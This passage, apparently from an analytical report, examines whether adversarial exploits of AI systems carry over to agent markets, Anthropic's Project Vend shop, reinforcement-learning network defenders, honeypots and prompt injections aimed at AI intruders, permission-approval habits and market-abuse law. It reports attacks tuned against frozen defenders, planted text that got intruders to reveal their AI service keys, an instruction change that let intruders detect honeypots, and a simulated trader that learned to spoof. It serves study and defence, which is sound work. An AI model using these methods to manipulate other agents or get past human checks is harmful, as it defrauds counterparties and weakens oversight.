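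Agents also strongly favoured the first offer they received. Depending on the model and market, they chose it 60% to 100% of the time, and almost never chose the third. The bias was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, and even then it chose the third offer only 13.3% of the time. Taking the first offer does the customer no harm if all three are equally good, but it becomes costly when a business with a fast connection and high prices answers before the better ones.

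Such a business would win on speed alone, so a weak specialist really could exploit the agent this way. An operator could easily prevent this by having the agent wait until several offers have arrived, or by having a simple program sort the offers by price before the agent sees them.

The agents made worse decisions when they had more options. When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from three to 100, the customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that agents contacted unsuitable businesses and then accepted early offers. If so, having many sellers protects an agent less than the bicycle example suggests, because the agent has to compare them.

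### The shop that gave too many discounts

People have also taken advantage of an agent in a real shop. For Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the company and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. The model chose the stock, set the prices and chatted with customers. According to the instructions Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, it was to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

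The agent lost money. Anthropic later recounted that employees goaded it into selling products at a substantial loss, and that tungsten cubes were a particular favourite. The employees had not trained against a copy of the agent, but they could keep asking after a refusal without penalty.

In the second phase, the shop got a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and an AI chief executive named Seymour Cash. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) notes that all these changes happened at once, so nobody knows how much the newer model contributed.

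The employees were probably better than Sonnet 3.7 at most of the job, so it is hard to tell whether they found an exploit or were just better at business. A better test would be to try the same requests on an inexperienced human shopkeeper. Most people would refuse to sell a metal cube for less than they paid for it, however often a customer asked. This makes the discounts look like a specific blind spot, similar to KataGo's with rings of stones, but nobody seems to have run the comparison.

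Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulated version of the business. IntuitionLabs notes that some models build up substantial wealth over a simulated year. A large balance shows that a model can manage stock and prices, but not that it could cope with office workers who try to bankrupt it for fun.

### Reputation

Most of these experiments ended before a cheated agent could warn others or refuse to trade again. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026), 18 language-model agents traded for 200 rounds. Each agent could produce only one of three goods and needed the other two, so all could gain by trading. But an agent could accept another's goods and deliver nothing in return.

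In one version, a public score recorded how often each agent had kept its word:

new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × latest result

An honest trade counts as 1 and a theft as 0, and every agent starts with a score of 1. An agent that steals once drops to 0.9 and needs 22 honest trades to get back above 0.99. An agent's long-run average score equals its share of honest trades, so one that steals in one trade out of ten will stay around 0.9. The score exposes a persistent thief, but an occasional one may still look trustworthy. A thief who can open new accounts gets a perfect score with each new account.

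Ng and Shen compared eight sets of trading rules for language-model agents. The best set let agents hand a trade to a neutral mediator, which could deliver both sides' goods or cancel the exchange. The researchers then attacked this market with hostile language-model agents, revising the attackers' instructions through six versions. The most damaging version reduced the honest agents' gains by 13.3%, but trade continued.

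This test is closer to the Go attacks than the others, because the attackers kept improving against a particular defence. But they had only six rounds of improvement, while the cyclic adversary learned from millions of moves. The researchers also measured the harm to honest agents, which isn't the same as the attacker's profit. Someone who wants to steal without ruining the market might choose a different attack.

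Reputation doesn't remove the incentive to cheat. In *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026), 25 agents hired each other for work such as data analysis. After seeing the finished work, the buyer had to pay at least half the agreed price but could withhold the rest. Agents formed lasting relationships in which each hired the other, but payment problems persisted even though agents could see each other's records. Every six rounds, the market removed the poorest agent and copied the richest. Unless other agents punish cheats, this rule rewards profitable cheating as well as good work.

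### Gaining together

An agent that is good at finding trades may make its trading partners richer. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each colour was worth a different amount to each player, and nobody knew the others' values. In one version of the game, players could let an AI agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash take their turns. Players who traded without the agent's help gained 21.6% more because of its proposals.

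In the chip game, an agent earned nothing from a proposal unless another player accepted it, so even a purely selfish agent had to offer something attractive. Players had little opportunity to deceive each other, though, because they exchanged offers without the free-form messages that Inject+Voss used. Such messages let an agent look for better trades, but also lie about them.

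## Do the Go findings apply to cybersecurity?

Cybersecurity resembles Go more than trade does, because an intruder's gain is usually the defender's loss. But people use "AI cyberattack" to mean three different things, and not all of them resemble the attack on KataGo.

| Situation | Who makes the mistake | Parallel in Go |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone fools an AI system that guards a network or screens files | The AI defender | KataGo misjudging a ring |
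| A network's owner uses decoys or planted text to mislead an AI intruder | The AI intruder | KataGo misjudging a ring |
| An AI system finds and uses flaws in ordinary software | The people who wrote or installed the software | None |

The Go experiments show that a capable AI system can make very bad decisions when an opponent steers it into situations it handles poorly. That matters for AI defenders and intruders, since both have to judge what they see. It matters little for an ordinary web server, which makes no judgements. An AI system that finds a bug in a server is more like KataGo beating an amateur through greater skill than like the adversary beating KataGo by steering it into mistakes.

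### How an intrusion differs from a game

Intruders usually know whether they have succeeded. Someone who tries to copy a file from another company's server either gets the file or doesn't, whereas a trader may need thousands of trades to find out whether a trick works. Clear results make it easier to train an attacker. In *Trident*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) took their training reward from a simulator's event logs, which record when an attacker takes over a machine or disrupts a service.

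Other differences favour the defender. Both Go players see the whole board, but an intruder often starts on a single machine and has to discover the rest of the network. A failed attempt may raise an alarm and permanently close that route, so the intruder may get only one try. The defender can also disconnect a machine, cancel a password or restore a server from a backup, whereas KataGo couldn't shut the adversary out of the game or restore a group it had lost.

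### Attackers trained against a frozen defender

Researchers have built network defenders that use reinforcement learning to decide how to respond to an intrusion. Many of these defenders compete in the CAGE challenges, a series of public contests. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) explains that entrants train a defender for a simulated network, and the organisers supply the attackers.

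Early winners looked almost perfect, but the one described in *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) faced only attackers that followed fixed scripts. In its worst test, which lasted 100 steps, it lost an average of 8.09 points. It would have lost 10 points for a single step with the most important server under an attacker's control.

In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) trained attackers to beat frozen copies of two particular defenders. Their simulated network, from the second CAGE challenge, has 13 machines, including an operational server that runs a critical service. The attacker starts on an ordinary user's computer and tries to reach that server and disrupt the service. The defenders were CardiffUni, which won the original challenge, and KEEP,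 a newer program whose neural network treats the computer network as a graph of linked machines.

The table shows the share of time steps in which each attacker disrupted the service, averaged over 1,000 simulated intrusions.

| Attacker | Against CardiffUni | Against KEEP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Either of the two original scripts | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with the contest's own scoring | 3% | 0% |
| Trained with rewards for partial progress | 66% | 0% |
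| Same training, plus the ability to flood machines with traffic | 61% | 43% |
| Same training, plus stealthier break-ins | 72% | 71% |
| Same training, plus both new abilities | 67% | 63% |

The trained attacker's 66% success rate against CardiffUni is probably the closest parallel to the attack on KataGo. The attacker had the same moves as the scripted attackers, which never succeeded, so its advantage came from choosing moves better. CardiffUni had learned one strategy for each of the two scripts and used a simple rule to pick between them, so it may have had no sensible reply to an attacker that behaved like neither.

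The attacker needed a lot of feedback to succeed. It reached only 3% with the contest's scoring alone, but 66% when it also earned a reward for each stage it completed on the way to the server. KataGo's adversary also relied on partial feedback early in its training.

No attacker got past KEEP to the server in the original network, which is encouraging. Still, Potteiger and colleagues tried only a few training methods, with four runs of each, and KEEP lost 42 points per intrusion against their best attacker, compared with 15 to 17 against the scripted ones. A longer or different search might have found an attacker that reached the server.

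The attacks that did beat KEEP are weaker evidence of bad judgement, because the researchers had changed the game. In the original network, the monitoring system notices 95% of break-ins, but it notices only 10% of the stealthier kind. An attacker needs at least two break-ins to get from a user's computer to the operational server. If the monitoring system notices each one with probability d, the chance that it misses both is:

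(1 − d)²

The stealthier method raises this chance from 0.25% to 81%. Any defender would struggle against an intruder it can hardly see.

Potteiger and colleagues then retrained KEEP against the new attackers. The attackers' success rates fell from 43%, 71% and 63% to 0%, 8% and 0%, and KEEP lost only a few more points to the old scripts than before. But they didn't train another set of attackers against the retrained KEEP, and the Go defences also looked good until researchers tested them that way.

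Masukawa and colleagues attacked four defenders from the fourth CAGE challenge, which has a larger network and a team of defending agents. They trained a separate attacker against each frozen defender. A small language model read a summary of earlier intrusions and wrote a plan, a second model turned the plan into a program, and the simulator ran the program and scored it. These attackers increased the defenders' losses by an average of 628% compared with the contest's own attack script.

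A simpler attacker trained by ordinary reinforcement learning raised losses by only 36% on average, and one defender lost about a third as much to this attacker as to the script. In another simulator, CyberWheel, the simpler attacker did slightly better than the language model, and both eliminated nearly all of the defender's reward. So training against a frozen defender can work very well, but the method has to suit the simulator.

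### Exploit or better attack?

A large drop in a defender's score doesn't prove that the attacker exploited the way it makes decisions. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, wrote an attacker by hand for the same challenge, without training it against any defender. It has the same moves as the contest's script, but it takes control of machines faster and spends more time on the actions that lower the defender's score. The table compares the average losses this attacker caused with those from Trident. H-MARL Expert is a defender that splits the job into smaller tasks and uses expert-written rules to choose between them.

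| Defender | Contest's script | Hand-written attacker | Attacker trained on this defender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KEEP | 187 to 202 | 1,116 | 2,084 |
| H-MARL Expert | 133 to 136 | 843 | 850 |

Training an attacker against H-MARL Expert did almost no more damage than using the hand-written attacker. The contest's scripted attacker is apparently just weak, and most of the 541% increase in losses comes from using a more competent one. Against KEEP, training nearly doubled the damage, so KEEP may also have a specific weakness. The comparison is rough because two research groups ran the tests separately.

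The non-transitivity test from Go has to be changed for cybersecurity, because attackers never play each other. The changed test compares two attackers against the same two defenders. If attacker A does more damage than attacker B to one defender but less to the other, a difference in general skill can't explain both results. Running every trained attacker against every defender would show how specialised the attackers are.

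In another result, the attacker's success looks more like general skill. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) tested several defenders against a learned attacker that none of them had faced in training. Every defender's score dropped significantly, including the score of one that used hand-written rules. The attacker may have preferred a shorter route through the network that set off fewer alarms, which would be a good strategy against almost any defender.

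The scores also measure more than damage. Rice and colleagues found that the simulator deducts one point each time a defender orders a machine restored. These deductions made up 41.4% of the points KEEP lost against the contest's script.

*Two Can Play That Game* (2018) gives a clearer case of an exploitable assumption. It studied a system for inspecting security alerts that was a candidate for real use. The system withstood the best attack that its own model of the problem allowed. The researchers then beat it by violating one of the model's assumptions, and used what they learned to make it resist that attack too.

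### From the simulator to a working network

Rice and colleagues know of no deployed defender that uses reinforcement learning to choose its responses. Companies automate some responses with fixed rules, which isolate or reinstall a machine when a particular warning appears. The attacks on KEEP and CardiffUni therefore show a risk that future products might have.

Moving a defender from a simulator to a real network is difficult in itself. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) divides the gap into differences between the simulated and real networks and possible flaws in how the designers described the defender's task. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) cites an early test in which defenders trained in the CAGE challenges' simulator succeeded only 66% of the time on a matching network of real software.

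*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on 37 virtual machines. An automated tool attacked the network for two hours while simulated employees did ordinary work. Defenders could shut machines down or disconnect them, but they lost points for doing either because people needed those machines. The "exploratory" attacker moved widely through the network, while the "guided" one targeted particular machines. The table gives the average total points lost to the attack and the defence, so lower is better.

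| Defender | Exploratory attacker | Guided attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No response at all | 10,875 | 2,883 |
| Hand-written rules | 12,157 | 9,525 |
| Reinforcement learning | 14,270 | 13,205 |
| Reinforcement learning with noisy training data | 8,597 | 5,812 |
| Human operators | 2,875 | 2,956 |

Every automated defender did more harm than good against the guided attacker. Ordinary users kept setting off false alarms, and the defenders responded by disabling healthy machines. The five human operators were much better at ignoring false alarms.

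An intruder who could set off false alarms on purpose might get such a defender to shut down much of its own network, without needing thousands of practice runs. Nyberg and colleagues also suspect that the attack tool gained time while defenders were busy with false alarms. A rule that isolates a machine after one warning could have the same weakness, much as Timber Hill's fixed pricing rule did.

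The gap between simulators and real networks also hinders attackers. Each of Potteiger's attackers practised on 12,500 simulated intrusions of 100 steps. On Du and Kiekintveld's test network, which runs real software, 100 steps take a little over eight minutes. The same practice there would take about 72 days of continuous break-ins, which a real company would be very unlikely to allow. An attacker could train in a simulator instead, but *No One Architecture Fits All* (2026) notes that researchers almost always develop and test attackers and defenders in a single environment. We therefore know little about whether such an attack would work on a different network.

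### A bypass of a commercial malware detector

Malware detectors are easier to rehearse against because anyone can buy one. In 2019, the security company Skylight Cyber showed how to fool Cylance's antivirus product, which used machine learning to decide whether a file was dangerous. The researchers studied their own copy and found that it rated files as safe too readily if they resembled a certain popular video game. When they added harmless material from the game to 384 malicious programs, the detector rated nearly 90% of them as safe. The programs still worked. Cylance disputed that the bypass was universal, but acknowledged the problem and released a fix.

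Like KataGo, the detector was good at its ordinary job but failed badly on inputs designed to mislead it. The attackers also had a frozen copy to practise on and a clear result after every attempt. But they found the flaw by examining the product rather than by training an adversary, and the flaw probably came from an attempt to stop the detector from wrongly blocking the game. This was one documented weakness in one product, so it doesn't show how common such weaknesses are.

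A company's private network defender would be harder to study this way, because the attacker couldn't buy a copy and the defender's behaviour might depend on the company's machines and users.

### Decoys for AI intruders

Defenders can use the same idea against an AI intruder. For decades, they have set up honeypots, which are fake machines or services that attract intruders and reveal their presence. An AI intruder reads whatever a honeypot returns, so defenders can also fill the honeypot with false information or prompt injections.

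*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) describes an early system called Mantis. It shows the intruder a fake service with an obvious weakness and sends the planted text only after the intruder has exploited it. By then the intruder's intentions are fairly clear, and the researchers found that intruders were easier to manipulate once they had made some progress.

Defences reportedly worked very well in several later tests. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) reports that a 2025 study by Ayzenshteyn and colleagues used false information and traps to protect all eleven of its practice machines. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites AgentSnare, which lures intruders into a fake machine simulated by a language model. No intruder exploited the real target in three attempts at each of 15 tasks.

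In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) ran a broader test and got a more modest result. They built a web application with a real flaw and placed beside it a decoy that adapted its replies to what the intruder had just done. Eight attack programs each made three attempts with each of two language models. They broke in 46 out of 48 times (95.8%) without the decoy and 38 out of 48 times (79.2%) with it.

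Two of the programs accounted for six of the eight break-ins that the decoy apparently prevented. When those two ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a smaller model, they succeeded in five of six attempts without the decoy and in none with it. Programs running on Claude models succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts without the decoy and in 16 with it. Three attempts per combination are too few to measure small effects, but this decoy did little against the strongest models.

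In nine runs, the decoy also got the intruder to reveal the secret key it used to access its AI service. Some models identified the request as a trap and refused. One program was safe because it kept the key where its attack tools couldn't reach it.

An intruder's operator can defend against decoys with very little effort. Cordeiro and colleagues ran the same attack program with two sets of instructions, one of which explained the telltale signs of well-known honeypots. The program correctly identified 19% of the honeypots without the explanation and 97% with it, and it mistook the real service for a honeypot only 0.7% of the time. The same signs appeared in both sets of runs, but without the explanation the models rarely took them as evidence of deception.

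This is a kind of adaptive attack, and it required only a change of instructions rather than thousands of processor-days. A honeypot with a new design might still work, because the explanation covered known designs. Planted instructions may become less effective, since *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that developers increasingly train models to resist them.

Even so, the conditions that helped KataGo's attackers often favour the network's owner. Many AI intruders run on models that anyone can rent or download, so the owner can test a decoy on the same model as often as necessary, but the intruder may see the network only once. Ordinary users have no reason to visit the decoy, so it also avoids the false alarms that the defenders had in the 37-machine test.

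### Contests between AI agents

In attack-and-defence contests, each team tries to break into the other's computer while protecting its own. These contests mostly test how well AI agents find and repair flaws in ordinary software.

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 such matches between teams of agents that all used Claude Sonnet 4. Both teams received identical vulnerable machines and had 15 minutes. One agent on each team attacked and another defended.

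| Result | Share of the 46 teams |
| --- | --- |
| Broke into the opponent's machine | 28.3% |
| Repaired at least one flaw in their own | 54.3% |
| Repaired a flaw and kept every service running | 23.9% |
| Did both and kept the opponent out | 15.2% |

The defenders seem to be ahead if any repair counts as a success, but under the two stricter standards the difference between attack and defence was not statistically significant. Those standards are closer to what a business needs, since a repair that takes the company's website offline may cost more than the intrusion. The defenders also had full access to their own machines, while the attackers began with only an address.

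*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) reports success rates of 20% to 40% in similar matches that included GPT-5, with very little success in attack. Both sets of results are more than a year old, and newer models would probably do much better at both attack and defense.

A contest in April 2026 tested the models' judgement instead. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes more than 18,000 battles in which 22 AI attackers tried to manipulate 21 AI defenders. The results depended heavily on the defending model. In later tests of one scenario, an attacker running on Claude Opus won all 15 battles against GPT-5.4, but only three of 15 against Opus itself. This contest is closer to the Go experiments than a software contest is, although its attackers adapted during a conversation rather than training for a long time against one victim.

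### Real intrusions by AI agents

In November 2026, Google's Threat Intelligence Group described what it considers the first fully automated AI cyberattack. The hackers used an AI system called exploit_agent, according to Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026). It was fast but not stealthy, and left plenty of evidence behind. YAC News' *AI now hacks on its own* (2026) adds that the system turned security patches into working attacks without human help.

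Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks by AI agents the same month. According to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026), four of the five succeeded, including two against operators of critical infrastructure.

These intrusions are serious, but they aren't evidence that the Go result carries over. An AI system that exploits a flaw in ordinary software doesn't depend on the victim's bad judgement, and the same attack would work on a company that uses no AI. The Go findings might still help the defenders, because the intruder is an AI system that they could mislead.

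### Patching

When a software company patches a fault in its code, attacks that depend on that fault usually stop working on every machine that installs the patch. KataGo's developers never found as complete a fix for ring attacks.

However, patching one flaw doesn't remove the rest. In *RvB* (2026), one AI agent attacked a system and reported what it found, and another repaired the code before the next round. The running total of successful attacks still rose from five to seven over five rounds, because the attacker kept finding new flaws.

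Current figures suggest that patches often come too late. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* examined 52 prominent flaws that attackers had used. Organisations fixed 88% of them more slowly than attackers exploited them, and attackers had working exploits for half of them before the flaws became public. Qualys puts the average time to exploit at minus seven days, meaning attacks typically begin a week before a patch exists. The company sells tools for managing such flaws. Its sample also leaves out the many flaws that nobody exploits, so these figures describe the worst cases.

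Other security companies report a similar trend. Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 the year before. Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* (2026) summarises Verizon's annual report on data breaches, in which 31% of breaches began with the exploitation of a software flaw. The median time to install a patch was also longer than the previous year's 32 days.

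An attacker doesn't need to be especially quick under these conditions. If a company installs a patch 32 days after its release, an attacker who takes five days to work out the flaw from the patch still has 27 days to use it. If an exploit already existed a week before the patch, the company is exposed for 39 days. AI systems that can build exploits from patches shorten the attacker's preparation, which leaves more of the 32 days for the attack. Installing patches sooner reduces that time for both human and AI attackers.

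CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that patches for flaws in learned systems often fix only part of the problem and may make the system slower or less accurate. But attacks on these flaws tend to be brittle and often fail outside the laboratory. A detector may also adapt to each customer's data, so an input that fools one customer's version may not fool another's. An attacker may therefore be able to exploit a flaw in a learned defender for longer than an ordinary software bug, but in fewer places.

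## Do human supervision and the law stop exploits?

People can switch off a trading program or a purchasing agent that is losing money, whereas a Go program plays on until the game ends. In some markets, they can also undo the program's trades and prosecute whoever profited. How much this protects a firm depends first on how quickly they act.

### Loss rate and delay

If an exploit takes r dollars per minute and runs for T minutes before anyone stops it, then:

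loss = r × T

The delay T includes the time people need to notice the problem, work out what is wrong and shut the program down. Checking an agent's accounts once a day may be enough if the agent can lose only $50 an hour, since it can lose at most $1,200 between checks. A program that can lose thousands of dollars a second could ruin a firm before the next daily check.

On 1 August 2012, a program at Knight Capital, an American broker, malfunctioned without being attacked and made 4 million unintended trades in about 45 minutes. The program was an order router, which splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. Knight lost more than $460 million, an average of about $10 million a minute.

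The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, investigated. Its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the accident to old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician failed to copy a new version of the router to one of eight servers. The new version reused a switch that had once activated the old code, so on that server, orders meant for a new feature set off the old code. In 2005, Knight had also moved the counter that this code relied on to detect when an order was complete, so the server kept buying and selling long after it had filled the 212 customer orders that triggered the old code.

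Knight's staff were watching but took a long time to stop the faulty trading, and their first attempt at a repair made it worse. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 emails that identified the error, but the firm hadn't designed these messages as alerts and people generally didn't read them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account. Their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The technology team then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old code on those servers too.

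No automatic control enforced that account's $2 million limit. By the end, Knight's unwanted positions added up to about $6.65 billion. If they grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second. Knight eventually lost about 7% of the value of these positions. At the same percentage loss, a control that worked instantly might have kept the loss to around $140,000, while one that took a minute would have allowed a loss of about $10 million.

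An American rule already required brokers to block orders that would take them past pre-set limits. Knight paid $12 million to settle charges under this rule, and the SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under it. Ten months before the accident, another Knight system had mistakenly used test data to quote real prices, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. The SEC criticised Knight for guarding only against a repeat of that fault, a weakness the Go defences shared.

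An attacker would struggle to collect money as fast as Knight lost it. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10%, and the gains went to whoever happened to be on the other side of those trades. The accident is good evidence of how fast an automated program can lose money, but not of how much an attacker could steal from one.

### Halts, limits and cancelled trades

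Stock exchanges have automatic controls that don't require anyone to understand what went wrong. In the United States, the price of most large companies' shares can't move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at either limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

Even a very short trading halt can help. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused trading in its main share-index contract for five seconds. According to a joint report by the SEC and the futures regulator that September, the contract's price stabilised when trading resumed and soon began to recover.

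Exchanges can also cancel trades. After the flash crash they cancelled more than 20,000, all at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier. After Knight's accident, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, whose prices had moved by 30% or more, and Knight's other trades stood. Exchanges have good reason to be strict, because the other party may have traded in good faith and already resold the shares. An exploit that costs its victim a fraction of a percent per trade would fall far below these thresholds.

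A firm can set much tighter limits on its own programs. Suppose it shuts a program down once the program loses $10,000 in a day, and the shutdown takes one minute. The table shows what happens at different rates of theft during an eight-hour trading day.

| Rate of theft | Time until the limit is reached | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million an hour | 36 seconds | about $26,700 |
| $100,000 an hour | 6 minutes | about $11,700 |
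| $1,000 an hour | never | $2 million over 250 trading days |

The limit works very well against fast theft but does nothing to stop slow theft. A lower limit would catch more thefts, but it would also stop the program on days when its losses were just bad luck. An attacker who learned the limit could trigger it to get a competitor out of the market, much as false alarms led the automated network defenders to disable healthy machines.

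### Losses too slow to notice

Noise makes patient theft more profitable than it looks. By the formula for telling a real edge from luck, a victim who loses μ per trade, with random variation σ, needs about ((z1 + z2) × σ / μ)² trades to notice. Multiplying by μ gives the total loss up to that point:

loss before detection = (z1 + z2)² × σ² / μ

Since μ is now in the denominator, a thief who takes less from each trade can take more in total before the victim has good evidence of a problem. Suppose each trade is worth $10,000 and the standard deviation is still 50 basis points. A thief who takes 10 basis points, or $10, per trade gets about $1,550 over 155 trades. One who takes $1 per trade gets about $15,500, but needs 15,500 trades.

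The slower thief earns ten times as much but needs a hundred times as many trades, and the victim may change its program in the meantime. Slow theft therefore suits an attacker who has found a lasting flaw and can use it many times a day. A firm that can sort its trades by counterparty would catch the thief much sooner.

People are also poor at noticing moderate losses without something to compare them with, as the fairness ratings in Anthropic's Project Deal suggest.

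### Approving requests by habit

Many language-model agents ask for permission before they run a command, spend money or send a message. In principle, this lets a person stop a harmful action before it happens, but people get tired of answering. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and each takes 30 seconds to check properly, its user needs an hour and forty minutes a day to check them all.

Anthropic said in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93% of permission requests. This rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because if only one request in 1,000 is harmful, someone who checks every request perfectly will still approve nearly all of them. But users who approve this often get little practice at refusing, and a malicious request reaches them among many harmless ones.

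Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides better evidence. It examined how people's behaviour changes as they get used to Claude Code. New users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening when something looked wrong.

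This change may be sensible, but it makes people's protection depend on the delay again. A programmer who interrupts an agent after five minutes can usually restore the old files, but interrupting doesn't help if the agent has already sent customers' data to a stranger. Anthropic's study also looked at agents that other companies had built on its models, and estimated that only 0.8% of their actions were irreversible. That low average is less reassuring than it seems, because an attacker would aim for exactly those actions.

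The data come from one company, mostly from programmers, and measure ordinary use instead of attacks. Programmers can often tell what a command will do by reading it. Someone approving a purchase may have less information than the agent about whether the price is fair, so their approval adds little protection against a misleading offer. Approval works better against attacks that redirect the agent's goals, because most people would notice a request to send their savings to an unknown account.

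To save people's attention for the requests that matter, a firm can let an agent read files and compare prices freely, cap its spending automatically, and have it ask a person only about actions that would be hard or impossible to undo.

### Spoofing and market abuse

Trades and messages that fool a program may be crimes. In American futures markets, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 explicitly bans spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them. For shares, prosecutors rely on broader laws against fraud and manipulation.

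Michael Coscia, a high-frequency trader, was the first person a jury convicted under the 2010 ban. In 2011 he used a program that placed a small order he wanted to fill and much larger orders on the other side of the market. The large orders made other traders, many of them also programs, expect the price to move. When they adjusted their prices, Coscia's small order went through, and his program cancelled the large ones within a fraction of a second. It then did the same in reverse to sell what he had bought. He made about $1.4 million in under three months.

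Coscia's lawyers argued that his large orders were real because anyone quick enough could have accepted them. But according to the appeals court's 2017 judgment, *United States v. Coscia*, other traders on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange filled about 36% of his small orders and only 0.08% of his large ones. His programmer testified that Coscia had wanted the large orders to work as decoys. Coscia received three years in prison, and the court upheld his conviction.

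Prosecutors had to prove Coscia's intent, which would be harder to do if a program had learned to spoof by itself, as Byrd's simulated trader did. The firm running the program might have a good defense if it hadn't noticed the spoofing, but would have a weak one if it had noticed and left the program running.

The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation depends less on intent. Orders, explicitly including those from algorithmic trading, can count as manipulation if they give, or are likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. A trader may escape liability by showing that they had a legitimate reason and followed a market practice accepted by the regulator. For the worst violations, national regulators must be able to fine individuals at least €5 million and companies at least €15 million or 15% of their annual turnover. A separate directive requires member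 states to make prison sentences available for serious, intentional cases.

Both sets of laws also cover spreading false news to move a price. The fake reports that Wang and Saxena showed to trading agents would therefore be legally risky to use for profit, even if no human read them.

Trading on a program's predictable mistakes, without false news or fake orders, is harder to classify as legal or illegal. The two Norwegians who beat Timber Hill's program made only real trades, and Norway's Supreme Court acquitted them by a single vote. Competition law may also not cover the pricing attack that leaves its victim as profitable as before, since the victim's owner never agrees to anything.

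### Computer-misuse law and striking back

Under computer-misuse laws, somebody who breaks into a server with an AI agent commits the same offence as somebody who types the commands. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act bans accessing a computer without authorisation and knowingly sending a program, code or command that causes unauthorised damage. Britain's Computer Misuse Act also bans unauthorised access.

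These laws are harder to apply to prompt injection. When a seller hides an instruction on his own website, the customer's agent visits the site and reads it, so the seller never logs in to anyone else's computer. If the instruction makes the agent delete files, the damage provision may apply. If it makes the agent overpay for a toaster, a fraud charge seems more fitting, because the seller deceived someone to get money.

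The same laws restrict defenders. They generally allow a company to run decoys on its own network and feed an intruder false information there. But going into the intruder's computer to delete stolen files or disable the attack is usually illegal, because the American statute has no exception for self-defence. A bill to create one was introduced in Congress in 2017 and again in 2019 but did not pass.

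The law affects some of the defences against AI intruders. Wang, Yu and Sun's decoy, which got an intruder to reveal the secret key to its AI service, was probably legal. Using that key to get into the intruder's account would be much riskier. There is good reason for caution, because attackers often work through other people's hacked machines, and a company that struck back might damage a hospital's server.

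### The Peraire-Bueno case

The closest legal test of exploiting an automated trader involved the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno. In April 2023 they made about $25 million in 12 seconds by exploiting trading bots on Ethereum, a public ledger (blockchain) that thousands of computers maintain.

Ethereum adds a new block of transactions every 12 seconds. The network picks a validator, a computer whose owner has put down a deposit, to propose each block. The order of transactions within a block can be worth money. Suppose somebody has announced a large purchase that will push a token's price from $1.00 to $1.10. A bot whose transaction is placed before it can buy at $1.00, then sell at close to $1.10 after the large purchase goes through.

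Such bots have to trust whoever assembles the block. If the validator could see their orders early, it could rearrange them. Most validators therefore use MEV-Boost, software that works with an intermediary called a relay. The relay keeps a block's contents hidden until the validator has signed it and so committed to publishing it unchanged. ("MEV" stands for maximal extractable value, the profit available from ordering transactions.)

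DL News' *Court dispatch* describes how the brothers used this system, according to prosecutors:

1. They set up more than a dozen validators and waited for the network to pick one.
2. They announced purchases designed as bait. The bots of three traders responded by committing about $25 million to buy tokens that few other people traded, planning to resell them moments later.
3. Their validator sent the relay an invalid signature, and a bug made the relay reveal the hidden block anyway.
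4. They replaced their own purchases with sales. The bots bought the tokens as planned, but the money went to the brothers, and nobody was left to buy the tokens at anything like that price.

This resembles the attack on KataGo. The brothers targeted particular bots, and according to the indictment they first sent test transactions to learn what would attract them. The bots followed predictable rules and could not detect that the situation was unusual. But those rules were reasonable as long as the relay kept the bots' transactions secret. The scheme relied on a bug in ordinary software as well as on the bots' predictability, so it is only partly an example of an adversarial strategy.

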